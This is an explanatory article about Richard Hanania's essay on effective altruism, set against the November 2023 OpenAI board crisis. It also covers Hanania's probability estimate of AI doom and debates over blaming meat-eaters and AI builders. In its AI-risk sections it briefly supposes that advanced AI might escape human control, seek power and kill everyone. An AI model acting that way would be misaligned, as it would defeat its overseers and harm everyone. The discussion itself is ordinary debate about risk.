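# Richard Hanania's Essay "Effective Altruism Thinks You're Hitler" and the OpenAI Board Crisis

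## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and why was effective altruism blamed?

"Effective Altruism Thinks You're Hitler" is an essay by Richard Hanania, an American political writer, on how the effective altruism movement judges other people. He published it in late 2023, around the time that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed within a week to take him back. An unusual legal arrangement gave OpenAI's six-member board control of a company worth more than $80 billion. Two of the four directors who voted to fire Altman had worked in effective altruism, and many commentators blamed the movement.

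### Effective altruism and its turn towards AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. Scholars at Oxford University first formalised the idea, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, and tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. They typically look for large, neglected problems that extra effort can reduce. In global poverty, for example, they support insecticide-treated bednets, which save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. Governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save a life. These figures are recent, but the reasoning was the same in 2023. A second cause is farmed animals. Nearly ten billion land animals a year live and die in American factory farms,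 yet advocacy against those farms receives $97 million a year, compared with about $5 billion for pet shelters. The third is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance from a pandemic or advanced AI.

Work on AI risk does well on the same tests, if one accepts the premises. If AI systems come to exceed human abilities, people might lose control of them, and the harm could fall on everyone. Yet only a few thousand researchers work on keeping such systems aligned with human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making them powerful. Many in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, which raises the stakes much further. A project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people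 alive today, and a longtermist would also count all the people who might live later. But nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of extinction, so the case for AI work relies on judgement far more than the case for bednets does.

Members noticed early that the movement was drifting towards existential risk. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history of the movement, quotes William MacAskill, one of its founders, who wrote in 2012 that new recruits tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and that arguments about existential risk often won them over later. The change became formal in 2016, according to the same article, when the movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy, made AI safety a priority and its careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, put AI at the top of its list of world problems. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who shared the movement's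 aims, complained in Vox that a cause once mostly about global poverty was turning into one that funded computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply from inside the movement, answered that EA had always meant challenging received wisdom and following the evidence. By 2022, longtermism was prominent enough to be the theme of MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, though the older causes kept their donors.

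### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any task a human can, for the benefit of everyone. The founders and their backers pledged $1 billion, but The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported that, by OpenAI's account, only about $130 million arrived. Computing power and talent cost far more, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit.

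Investors in the subsidiary signed an unusual agreement. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a legal account of the arrangement, it put the nonprofit's board in charge and committed the business to the nonprofit's charitable purposes. Microsoft invested $13 billion and got no seat on the board. OpenAI's charter stated that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove other directors. The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered financially because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology.

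Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's could not. In *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, Confino (2023) quoted Karen Brenner of New York University's business school as saying that the board could act unilaterally. She added that people who supply the capital have a great deal of say, whatever the governance documents provide, and this turned out to matter. Microsoft also supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's products.

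All of this was public, and Altman had presented it as a virtue. In June 2023 he told Bloomberg it was important that the board could fire him. By November 2023 departures had left the board with six members, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, as BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out. OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

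### The firing and the return

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors voted to fire Altman. In an announcement posted the same day, the board gave as its reason that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). It did not say what he had concealed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. Brockman had not known in advance about the meeting to fire Altman, and he resigned from the company when he heard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly learned of the firing a minute before the public did.

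Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On the night of Sunday 19 November the board refused and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as a second interim chief executive. Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

That offer made the staff's threat credible when, on Monday 20 November, they circulated a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 people signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon. By the end of the day 747 of 770 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist,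 who had voted for the firing three days earlier, also signed and apologised for his part in it. The letter alleged that when the remaining executives urged the directors to step down, the directors replied that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. This allegation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried in an Associated Press report, did the board a lot of damage. It is the staff's version of a private conversation, although one can see how a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and none to shareholders, might reach such a view.

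Besides loyalty to Altman, employees probably had a financial motive for signing the letter. The firing had disrupted a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (O'Brien, 2023) named the three members of the new board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to stay from the old board. The return became official on Wednesday 29 November, when OpenAI published messages from Altman and Taylor under the title *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Altman and Taylor confirmed that Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were no longer on the board, gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's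 seat, and promised an independent review of what had happened.

### Counting the effective altruists

EA's share of the responsibility for this depends partly on who the directors were. The press disagreed about how many of the six belonged to the movement.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Voted to fire Altman | Tie to EA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | No known tie |
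| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and board chairman | No | No known tie |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes | Similar worries about AI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Yes | Business links to a major EA donor |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | Board member of Effective Ventures UK, a charity that housed several EA organisations |
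| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Yes | Former employee of Open Philanthropy |

The news site Semafor wrote that three directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, had "deep ties" to the movement. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* found little evidence for including D'Angelo. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire who funds Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Semafor also wrote that he had echoed EA's concerns about AI, but provided no links to support this. None of the long-time effective altruists whom Obsolete's writer asked considered D'Angelo one of them. The writer also searched the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. The search is only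 rough evidence, since a person can share a movement's outlook without being mentioned on its forum. But a business association with a donor is weak support for the claim that D'Angelo had "deep ties" to the movement.

Others counted only two directors with ties to effective altruism. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter column from 20 November, named Toner and McCauley as the directors who had worked in the movement. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, an article in Wired, also counted two directors associated with EA and noted that both had lost their seats. This count is better because it rests on jobs and board memberships, which anyone can check. It also shows that OpenAI was wrong when it said, before the crisis, that none of its directors were effective altruists.

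Sutskever's connection to EA is less clear. Semafor did not include him in its three but described his views on AI as generally sympathetic to EA. Obsolete objected that the same could be said of Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking, who also worried about machines more intelligent than people. That objection seems right, because although fear of advanced AI is common in EA, many people came to it independently.

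Orlowski went furthest, asserting in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, published in the online magazine Spiked, that everyone on the board was an EA enthusiast. He offered no evidence about individual directors, and the claim would include Altman himself.

By any of these counts, effective altruists had too few votes to control the board. A decision needed four votes, and Toner and McCauley had two. Semafor counted three effective altruists, who would still have needed the vote of Sutskever, a co-founder of the company. The EA directors may have persuaded the others, or all four may have reached the same view separately.

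### Blame within days

On the morning of Monday 20 November, while staff were still signing the letter, Fortune ran a column titled *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023). Roberts conceded that nobody could be sure how much the movement had contributed, but predicted that the affair would make it less popular anyway. He also cited other commentators. The technology writer James Ball had titled part of his critique of OpenAI's management structure "It all starts with effective altruism". Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", then the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want AI development to slow down.)

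The Wall Street Journal linked EA to the crisis in a headline, *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI* (2023). It presented the firing as a sign of EA's influence and Altman's return as a sign of its limits. Semafor criticized the competence of EA's followers, who it said "seem to be more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Orlowski called the movement a cult and compared it to QAnon, the American conspiracy theory.

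The directors' silence encouraged people to blame effective altruism. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour but declined to give an example, even as its own chief scientist changed sides. Shear denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety but would not say why it had. People looking for an explanation had little to go on except the directors' biographies. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, a movement known for its fear of AI, while Altman was selling AI as fast as he could. It was reasonable to guess that this conflict had led to the firing, but the guess was still unconfirmed.

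Readers were also ready to think badly of EA because of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been the movement's most famous donor. He had taken MacAskill's advice to "earn to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to give it away. FTX collapsed in November 2022. In November 2023, the same month as the events at OpenAI, a jury convicted him on seven charges over the theft of about $10 billion from customers and investors. Critics concluded that a movement so intent on results would excuse any means, although EA's own introduction explicitly rejects that reasoning. Roberts opened his column by noting that Bankman-Fried and OpenAI's Sam Altman share a first name, and Platformer wrote that EA's reputation had "cratered" along with Bankman-Fried's fortunes.

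The comparison was a poor fit because Bankman-Fried ran a company with almost no safeguards against its founder, while Altman answered, at least on paper, to a board that could remove him. Obsolete noted the irony, and recalled that in April 2018 a group of effective altruists at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had tried to force him out for dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power to do it and resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, but he remained a trustee of its American branch until 2019. Bankman-Fried had also once been Semafor's largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch. Semafor's article on EA and OpenAI mentioned his role in the movement but not his investment.

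## What does Hanania's essay argue?

*Effective Altruism Thinks You're Hitler* mostly defends effective altruism. Hanania calls the movement "necessary and mostly correct" and argues that so many people dislike it because it makes them feel guilty. He never mentions OpenAI, its board or artificial intelligence, so he takes no position on whether effective altruists were to blame for Altman's firing.

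Hanania is president of the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, an American think tank. He also writes a newsletter in which he attacks progressive identity politics and, almost as often, the American right. In August 2023 HuffPost revealed that around 2010 he had written for white-supremacist websites under the pseudonym Richard Hoste. He admitted it and wrote that he now found many of his old beliefs repulsive.

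### A reply to Scott Alexander

Hanania was answering a blog post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and long-time supporter of effective altruism. In the post, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, Alexander complained that the only two things critics from every side could agree the movement had ever done were endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the coup at OpenAI. Pablo (2023), a user of the EA Forum, linked to the post there on 29 November 2023, the day OpenAI made Altman's return official. Hanania says Alexander's post appeared "recently", so his own essay probably dates from the very end of November or from December.

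Alexander counts the board affair both for and against the movement. He lists among its achievements, half in jest, that it got two seats on the board and "held majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend". The movement had a majority only if D'Angelo or Sutskever counts as an effective altruist, and Alexander admits in a footnote that he is not sure how to count D'Angelo. He also lists the firing among the movement's "comparatively minor" mistakes. He weighs these mistakes against about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria, a rough figure he pieced together from charities' own estimates.

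Hanania estimates that effective altruist charities save about 50,000 lives a year, and he compares this with causes that Americans care about. Ending American gun deaths (20,000 a year), curing melanoma (8,000) and AIDS (13,000), and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11 (3,000) would together save 44,000. Yet he writes that the public hardly notices these saved lives and complains that all the movement ever does is "cause corporate boardroom drama".

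Hanania quotes this passage at length, and its remark about boardroom drama is his essay's only reference to OpenAI. He thinks anyone who reads Alexander's comparison will conclude that Alexander considers them stupid for worrying so much about terrorism and school shootings, and immoral for valuing their fellow citizens so far above foreigners. Hanania agrees with Alexander on both points. But he thinks people notice the insult even when it is unstated, and that Alexander's defence of the movement therefore shows why people hate it.

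### Why people hate the movement, in Hanania's view

His explanation relies on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost everyone is partly utilitarian. Conservatives, liberals and socialists all defend their policies by saying that they lead to more happiness and less suffering.
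2. Effective altruists apply this standard much more consistently than other people do, and by doing so they show others how far they fall short of it.
3. The others suspect that the criticism is correct, but they do not want to make the sacrifices it calls for.
4. Few people can comfortably admit to being selfish, so they get angry and look for faults in the critic.
5. Therefore effective altruism offends people of every political persuasion by its very nature, whatever its members do.

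The "you" in the title refers to nearly everyone outside the movement. Conservatives like its scepticism about socialism but recoil from its secularism and its indifference to national borders. Liberals like its attacks on prejudice and religious doctrine, but they see themselves as making the world better, and effective altruists imply that they are bad at it. Hanania thinks this is worse than open hostility because the movement "pretends to come as a friend".

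Hanania bases most of his case that effective altruism condemns ordinary behavior on two of the movement's beliefs. The belief that a foreigner's life matters as much as a compatriot's makes ordinary political priorities look absurd, and the belief that animal suffering counts makes ordinary meals look cruel. He also gives the example of donating a kidney to a stranger. He leaves out the movement's work on AI, which Alexander had listed among its proudest achievements, and does not discuss what effective altruists think of the people who build AI.

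Hanania's main evidence is the response to Alexander's writing about donating a kidney. Alexander didn't tell readers that they ought to do the same, but some responded with anger and with objections that Hanania found nonsensical. Hanania himself thought that donating was a nice thing to do and that he would never do it, because he is selfish. He believes most people cannot admit their selfishness to themselves, so they invent principles about bodily integrity. This explanation is plausible for some of the commenters, but it rests on highlights from one comment section. It also doesn't fit the anger over OpenAI well. Brian Armstrong, for example, complained that the board had destroyed $80 billion of value, a loss he could be angry about without feeling guilty.

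### What the comparison with Hitler means

The comparison to Hitler comes from the essay's argument about animals. Željka Buturović, a reader of Hanania's earlier article on why he eats meat, had pointed out that if factory farming is the worst crime in history, everyone except a handful of vegans is worse than Hitler. She took this as a sign that utilitarianism had gone beyond the point where it is useful.

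Hanania first answers that few individuals have anything like Hitler's share of the blame. If factory farming is as bad as the Holocaust and six billion people eat meat, each of them bears one six-billionth of the responsibility, which he says "isn't that big of a deal". (The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, so a meat-eater's share would be a thousandth of one death.) But he thinks whole societies are collectively as responsible for terrible atrocities as Nazi Germany was. He concedes that a more accurate title would have said that effective altruism thinks "you're all collectively Hitler", and that he exaggerated to get more clicks.

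Hanania starts from the premise that a person is as bad as the suffering he causes, and applies it to a few individuals. On this view, the chief executive of Tyson Foods, a large American meat producer, is "something close to a Hitler". Someone who takes a job at a factory farm because picking fruit pays $2 an hour less might be a "mini-Saddam or a Castro". Hanania derives these judgments from the premise and quotes no effective altruist who makes them.

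Hardly anyone judges people this way in practice, and Hanania asks why. He imagines a neighbour who raises pigs for food in his cellar, keeps them in cramped crates in permanent darkness, and docks their tails without pain relief. Everyone would want to avoid this man, though almost everyone who buys pork pays for similar treatment. For readers who insist that humans matter and animals do not, he makes the same point by comparing a man who tortures household pets with one who eats meat.

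Hanania argues that people judge someone by whether he breaks the norms of his society. He rejects the alternative explanation that hurting an animal with your own hands reveals something about you that buying animal products does not. Hitler did not kill people with his own hands while in power, and people think a slaughterhouse worker who kills chickens by hand is hardly worse than someone in a call centre. Hanania suggests that we evolved to judge this way because a person who commits only the atrocities his society accepts is psychologically normal and so probably safe to live beside. You would let your daughter marry the Tyson executive's son, for example, but keep her away from someone who kills cats for fun.

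Hanania argues that people say Hitler was evil because of the suffering he caused, but actually condemn him for causing it in ways that their norms forbid. He thinks these intuitions make sense as self-protection but "make little sense" as ethics. Buturović had used the same intuitions as evidence against the theory, whereas Hanania keeps the theory and explains the intuitions away. The main philosophical question the essay raises is whether he is entitled to do this.

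### A defender who declines to join

Hanania finds the arguments for vegetarianism "basically irrefutable" but still eats meat. He has replaced much of the chicken and shrimp in his diet with beef and pork, which effective altruists say removes most of the harm. A cow yields far more meat than a chicken, so fewer animals suffer for the same number of meals. He estimates that this change in diet, along with his articles supporting animal rights, puts him at least at the 90th percentile of goodness, and says he would rather excel at honesty and bravery.

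Hanania considers three options for the movement without settling on one. Effective altruists could carry on and accept the anger. They could openly present themselves as an elite, as communist vanguards did. Or they could promote their causes without calling themselves a movement, since campaigns against malaria anger nobody. Hanania is drawn to the last option, writing that perhaps there should be "effective altruist philosophers, but not an effective altruist movement". But he also thinks the label helps numerate people find one another, and early in the essay he says that abolishing the movement would probably be a mistake.

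In *Why EA Will Be Anti-Woke or Die*, which he wrote in early 2023, soon after Time magazine reported on sexual harassment among effective altruists, he had worried about nearly the opposite danger, that the movement would lose its identity and merge into ordinary liberalism. New movements attract nonconformists, he argued, but as they grow they take on the values of the class they recruit from, and effective altruism recruits from an educated class that votes Democratic. He took Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform as a warning, because he thought no impartial calculation would have picked that cause. He believed that every movement ends up either "woke" (his word for progressive views on race and gender) or anti-woke, so he urged effective altruists to be anti-woke.

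Much of that case depends on claims about biology. Hanania asserts that men will always dominate leadership for biological reasons, and suggests that a rational movement would also have to address group differences in IQ. He offers almost no evidence for either claim. HuffPost's revelations a few months later give readers good reason to be wary of this part of his thinking.

The earlier essay contains an early form of the later one's argument. Hanania defines rationalism, the intellectual movement from which he thinks effective altruism grew, as the belief that fewer topics should be off limits to cost-benefit analysis. In his view, most people already reason in a utilitarian way about things they do not hold sacred, such as capital gains tax. Rationalists reason this way about everything, including organ sales, and other people find this repulsive even though they admire reason in general.

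### How Hanania gets to a 4% risk from AI

Hanania gives his opinion on AI in a separate essay, *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, which explains why he doubts the "AI doomers", a critics' label for people who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. That essay probably dates from 2024, since he mentions that the Pentagon had recently debunked reports of UFOs. He compares the doomers' forecast with the belief that aliens have visited Earth, which requires, among other things, aliens who can travel between stars but are so clumsy that people keep photographing them. He argues that because a long story can fail at any step, a sceptic needs to be right about only one objection, so many weak objections can add up to a strong case.

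He lists eight objections and gives each a probability that he says he "just made up". If the objections are independent, the chance that all eight are false is the product of their individual chances of being false. The last column of the table shows this product shrinking with each added objection.

| Objection | Chance that it is true | Chance that doomers are still right |
|---|---|---|
| Greater intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% | 75% |
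| Aligning AI with human values proves fairly easy | 30% | 53% |
| AI seeks power only if people program it to | 25% | 39% |
| AI will simply be benevolent | 10% | 35% |
| AI finds it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% | 32% |
| Powerful AIs keep one another in check | 10% | 29% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% | 19% |
| "Intelligence" is not a single general ability | 35% | 12% |

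That leaves a 12% chance that AI is an existential risk. Hanania then sees a 40% chance that AI will end humanity whatever anyone does, and a 40% chance that a solution exists but politics will prevent people from reaching it. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.6 twice, once for each of these obstacles, gives about 0.04. The 4% is his estimate that AI both threatens humanity and can be dealt with. His estimate of the danger itself is 12%, although he expects that objections he has not thought of would lower it.

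The weak point is the assumption that the objections are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the odds of the others. The objections clearly overlap. If alignment turned out to be hard, for example, it would become less likely that AI seeks power only when someone programs it to. Hanania concedes that the objection about power may be part of the one about alignment, and that diminishing returns and doubts about general intelligence are "conceptually pretty close". Merging each of these pairs and keeping the higher probability raises the 12% to 22% and the 4% to 8%. If all eight objections overlapped as much as possible, the chance that at least one was true would be only 35%, and the chance that the doomers are right would be 65%.

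Hanania replies that he could also divide the objections more finely, for instance by listing every way of solving alignment, and that this would make the doomers' case look worse. But dividing a 30% chance into parts doesn't change the total. Finer division helps his case only if it reveals possibilities he had left out.

A reader also objected that the same method works in reverse. One could list eight ways in which AI might kill everyone, note that only one of them has to happen, and give them the percentages in the table, which would produce an 88% chance of doom. This is a good objection because it shows that the answer depends heavily on who draws up the list. But the two lists are not quite equivalent, because some of Hanania's objections, such as a permanent halt in research, would block every route to disaster at once. An honest estimate would have to combine both lists. Hanania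 defends his method by arguing that the side with the elaborate story bears the burden of proof. The doomers would answer that their story is simple and that his depends on luck.

Even 4% is a very large risk by effective altruist standards. Averting a 4% chance of everyone's death would save, on average, about 320 million of the eight billion people alive today. Hanania accepts that the risk is high enough for people to work on and applauds those who look for "narrow technical fixes", but he objects to lobbying for government control of the industry. He argues that AI that does not kill us will be a huge benefit, and that frightened politicians could delay it indefinitely, as they did with nuclear power.

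Hanania had once been much more alarmed. Just after ChatGPT's release, he wrote in *Links and Best of Twitter, 12/9* (Hanania, 2022) that he was considering dropping everything else to work on the problem. In the later essay, he says his instincts had always been against the doomers, but admits that this could be motivated reasoning, since he hated the idea of giving up his usual subjects for a narrow technical one. He accuses effective altruism's critics of something similar, resisting an argument because of what it would demand of them.

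Hanania still seems to have been a sceptic in mid-2025. On 28 June that year, Liron Shapira, a podcaster who campaigns for a pause in AI development, released an almost two-hour debate with him, *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira* (2025). Shapira introduced him as someone who finds the arguments for doom unconvincing, and went through seven of his eight objections one at a time. He left out the objection that AI research would stagnate. Hanania had rated it one of the two most probable on his list, but AI's rapid progress since then has made it look much weaker. Without that objection, his 12% estimate would be 19%. It is unclear whether he has revised his estimate since the debate.

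## Does effective altruism imply that ordinary people and AI builders do great evil?

Hanania compares meat producers to Hitler but never extends the comparison to AI builders. He easily could, since even the lower of his two risk estimates, 4%, would be a terrible chance to take with everyone's life. Effective altruists' premises do imply that ordinary people cause or allow a great deal of suffering, and that some AI builders may be doing something worse. But calling any of these people a Hitler requires the further premise that a person is as bad as the harm he causes. Hanania adds that premise himself, and effective altruists don't have to accept it.

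### The argument that they do great harm

The argument about strangers comes from Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher whose article *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) helped to inspire the movement. If you pass a shallow pond in which a small child is drowning, you clearly ought to wade in, even though you will muddy your clothes. Singer explains this with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to. The principle applies however far away the child is and however many other people could help. Anyone who can spare $5,500, GiveWell's rough estimate of the cost of saving a life, is therefore in much the same position as the passer-by. Singer himself concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to spend the money on clothes we don't need.

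Several people who commented on Hanania's essay denied that preferring one's own people is immoral. One wrote that finding a job for a homeless person in his town also makes his own surroundings safer, and that he should plainly love his wife more than his neighbour. He thought it circular to condemn such preferences by assuming that all lives count equally. That is a fair objection to Hanania, who agrees that valuing compatriots so far above foreigners is immoral. It is weaker against Singer, whose argument requires only that a distant child's life matters more than a set of clothes. A man can accept that and still love his wife above everyone else. Another reader said that he and his wife knew which local charities were well run, and that he saw no reason to believe strangers about mosquito nets. GiveWell publishes its research, but few donors will check it.

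The argument about factory farming is harder to dismiss than a complaint that people give too little, because it concerns harm they pay for. Animals can suffer, and their suffering matters to some degree whatever their species. Factory farms cause a great deal of suffering, and customers keep them in business even though most could easily eat something else. American factory farms raise nearly ten billion land animals each year, about 29 for every American, and most of them are chickens.

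How bad this is depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, and nobody has a good way of measuring that. One reader argued that smarter animals probably suffer more, so Hanania may have made things worse by replacing chicken with pork. A former member of the movement writes in *Why I left EA* that they value animals very little compared with humans, and had prioritized farmed animals only because there are so many of them. They still endorse veganism, so a person can reject the movement's priorities and agree with it about meat.

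For AI, the argument relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On this measure, building AI looks grave even by a sceptic's estimate. If Hanania's 4% were the chance that AI kills everyone alive today, for example, the expected death toll would be 320 million, about four times that of the Second World War.

A fair calculation would also count the benefits. If AI prevented one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, or six million a year, it would take 53 years to offset 320 million. That favours caution if caution removes the danger and doesn't permanently lose the benefits, as Hanania fears it would.

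A 4% chance isn't tiny, so this calculation is unlike Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Critics often make that comparison, but a better objection is that Hanania made up the probabilities behind the 4%. A person doesn't have to be a utilitarian to object to a 4% chance of everybody dying, but the former member also stopped valuing work on existential risk, on the grounds that it depends on expected-value calculations.

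### From great harm to a Hitler

Hitler wanted his victims dead, whereas a meat-eater would be just as happy if no animal had suffered, and an AI engineer would be delighted if the product turned out to be safe. This difference in intent doesn't completely excuse them. In an EA Forum discussion about eating meat, one commenter argued that people who know with substantial certainty that an animal will suffer are responsible for its suffering whether or not they want it, and pointed out that criminal law often treats knowledge this way. That seems right, but a person can be responsible for a harm without being as bad as someone who sought it. The argument also applies less well to AI builders, who, on Hanania's numbers, don't know that anyone will die. They are taking a risk, and if the risk is unjustified, the closest legal term is recklessness.

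Ignorance excuses people to some extent, though less if they deliberately avoided finding out. Many shoppers have never looked into how farms treat pigs, and many engineers sincerely think that talk of extinction is silly. Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind can't use this excuse, because in May 2023 they signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The builders who take the danger most seriously are therefore the most open to blame for adding to it. They usually reply that others would build AI anyway and take less care.

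Hanania excuses the individual meat-eater by dividing the total harm by six billion, but the philosopher Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why this is a bad way to count. In an example adapted from his, four people are enough to raise a platform and save a hundred trapped miners. If you join them as a fifth, your share of the rescue is twenty lives, but you have saved nobody, and you would have done better to save ten people elsewhere. We should instead count the difference each person's own act makes. For an American meat-eater, that might be around 2,000 animals over seventy years. Whether this "isn't that big of a deal", as Hanania puts it, depends on how much each animal's suffering counts, not on how many other people eat meat.

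The same goes for AI staff. Suppose one company's work raises the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. That adds eight million expected deaths, or 2,000 per employee if the company has 4,000. But an engineer has made almost no difference if the company could easily have hired someone just as good. A chief executive or an exceptional researcher may have added far more than 2,000 expected deaths.

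This way of counting measures harm but would be a strange way to measure blame. A guard at a Nazi camp was also replaceable, and few people would think better of him for it. Utilitarians have long treated harm and blame separately. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out that praising and blaming people are also acts, which a utilitarian should judge by their own effects. An act can therefore be seriously wrong even if blaming the person who did it would be pointless or unfair.

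The distinction also weakens Hanania's argument that shunning the neighbour who tortures pigs in his cellar makes sense as self-protection but not as ethics. A utilitarian has good reason to care what someone is likely to do next. A commenter on the essay described rules such as "thou shalt not kill" as utilitarianism's allowance for human fallibility. If that is right, a man who ignores such rules whenever he sees fit has a worse character than one who buys bacon, even if they cause equal suffering. Hanania can fairly say that our intuitions don't prove meat-eating harmless, but it doesn't follow that the head of a meat company is close to a Hitler. His milder claim, that whole societies can share responsibility for an atrocity, is easier to defend because it concerns the scale of the harm, not anyone's character.

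### How much the movement asks of people

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, defends effective altruism in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), a draft dated 16 November 2023, the day before the board fired Altman. He describes the movement's underlying philosophy as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". On his account, promoting the general welfare should be among a person's central projects in life, but it need not be the only one. The philosophy also does not require anyone to give up rules against harming some people to help others.

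Chappell responds to the worry about judgement by arguing that advice need not carry censure. Someone who gives to a good charity when another would do more has made a practical mistake, but the gift was already beyond the call of duty, and nobody has standing to criticise the giver. He thinks it may still be reasonable to criticise a fairly wealthy person who gives nothing, or a donor whose choice is egregiously wasteful. He also leaves open whether effective altruists could defend stronger obligations, as Singer does. But the minimal version of the movement doesn't condemn ordinary people.

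This reply works much better for the drowning child than for meat or AI. Someone who gives to the second-best charity has still helped somebody, but someone who pays for animals to suffer, or who risks everyone's life, has done harm, and it would be odd to say only that stopping would be "even better". Effective altruists with the most pessimistic views about farms or AI also need the distinction between harm and blame.

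In practice the movement's writers tend to be polite about ordinary people. Schubert and Caviola (2024) begin *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* by praising people's generosity. Americans give about $500 billion a year, roughly 2% of GDP, and 23% of them volunteer. Schubert and Caviola complain only that much of this help could achieve more. One of Hanania's commenters, who belonged to the movement, wrote that its careers advisers tell people not to donate more than they can afford, and that the senior effective altruists the commenter knew led well-rounded lives. The commenter thought it would be enough if 10% of the population worked this way and almost everyone else kept the idea in mind when trying to do good.

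Other readers found even the mild version offensive. When one noted that Singer admits to favouring his own children and grandchildren without a great ethical justification, another replied that a gathering where people seriously debate such a thing is "an insane asylum". This reader objected to the request for a justification, so asking for a smaller donation would not have helped.

Chappell is sometimes harsher. In *What Effective Altruism Means to Me*, a list of his beliefs, he repeats that nobody has to devote their whole life to doing good, but he also argues that talking someone out of giving $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities would cause about ten deaths a year. He concludes that most public critics of the movement are making the world worse, deliberately or through negligence, and calls such conduct "vicious, bad, and wrong". A frequent critic who writes as titotal replied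 point by point and agreed with most of the list. But titotal noted that the same arithmetic applies to anyone who persuades a donor to move money from GiveWell's charities to work on AI risk, which titotal considers ineffective. If causing deaths by giving bad advice makes someone vicious, either Chappell's opponents or many of his allies are vicious, depending on who is right about AI.

### How effective altruists treat the people who build AI

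Effective altruists would presumably avoid AI builders if they really thought of them as monsters, and some do want to avoid them. In about 2022, a user of the EA Forum asked why so many people they met at the movement's gatherings worked on making AI more powerful, when this seemed to be "the single worst thing" anyone there could do. The writer argued for ostracism, since effective altruists would probably shun a lobbyist for nuclear weapons makers, and guessed that at least 20% of the movement thought ordinary work on AI capabilities was terrible. The writer's main example was OpenAI, and he or she also blamed 80,000 Hours for listing ordinary jobs there.

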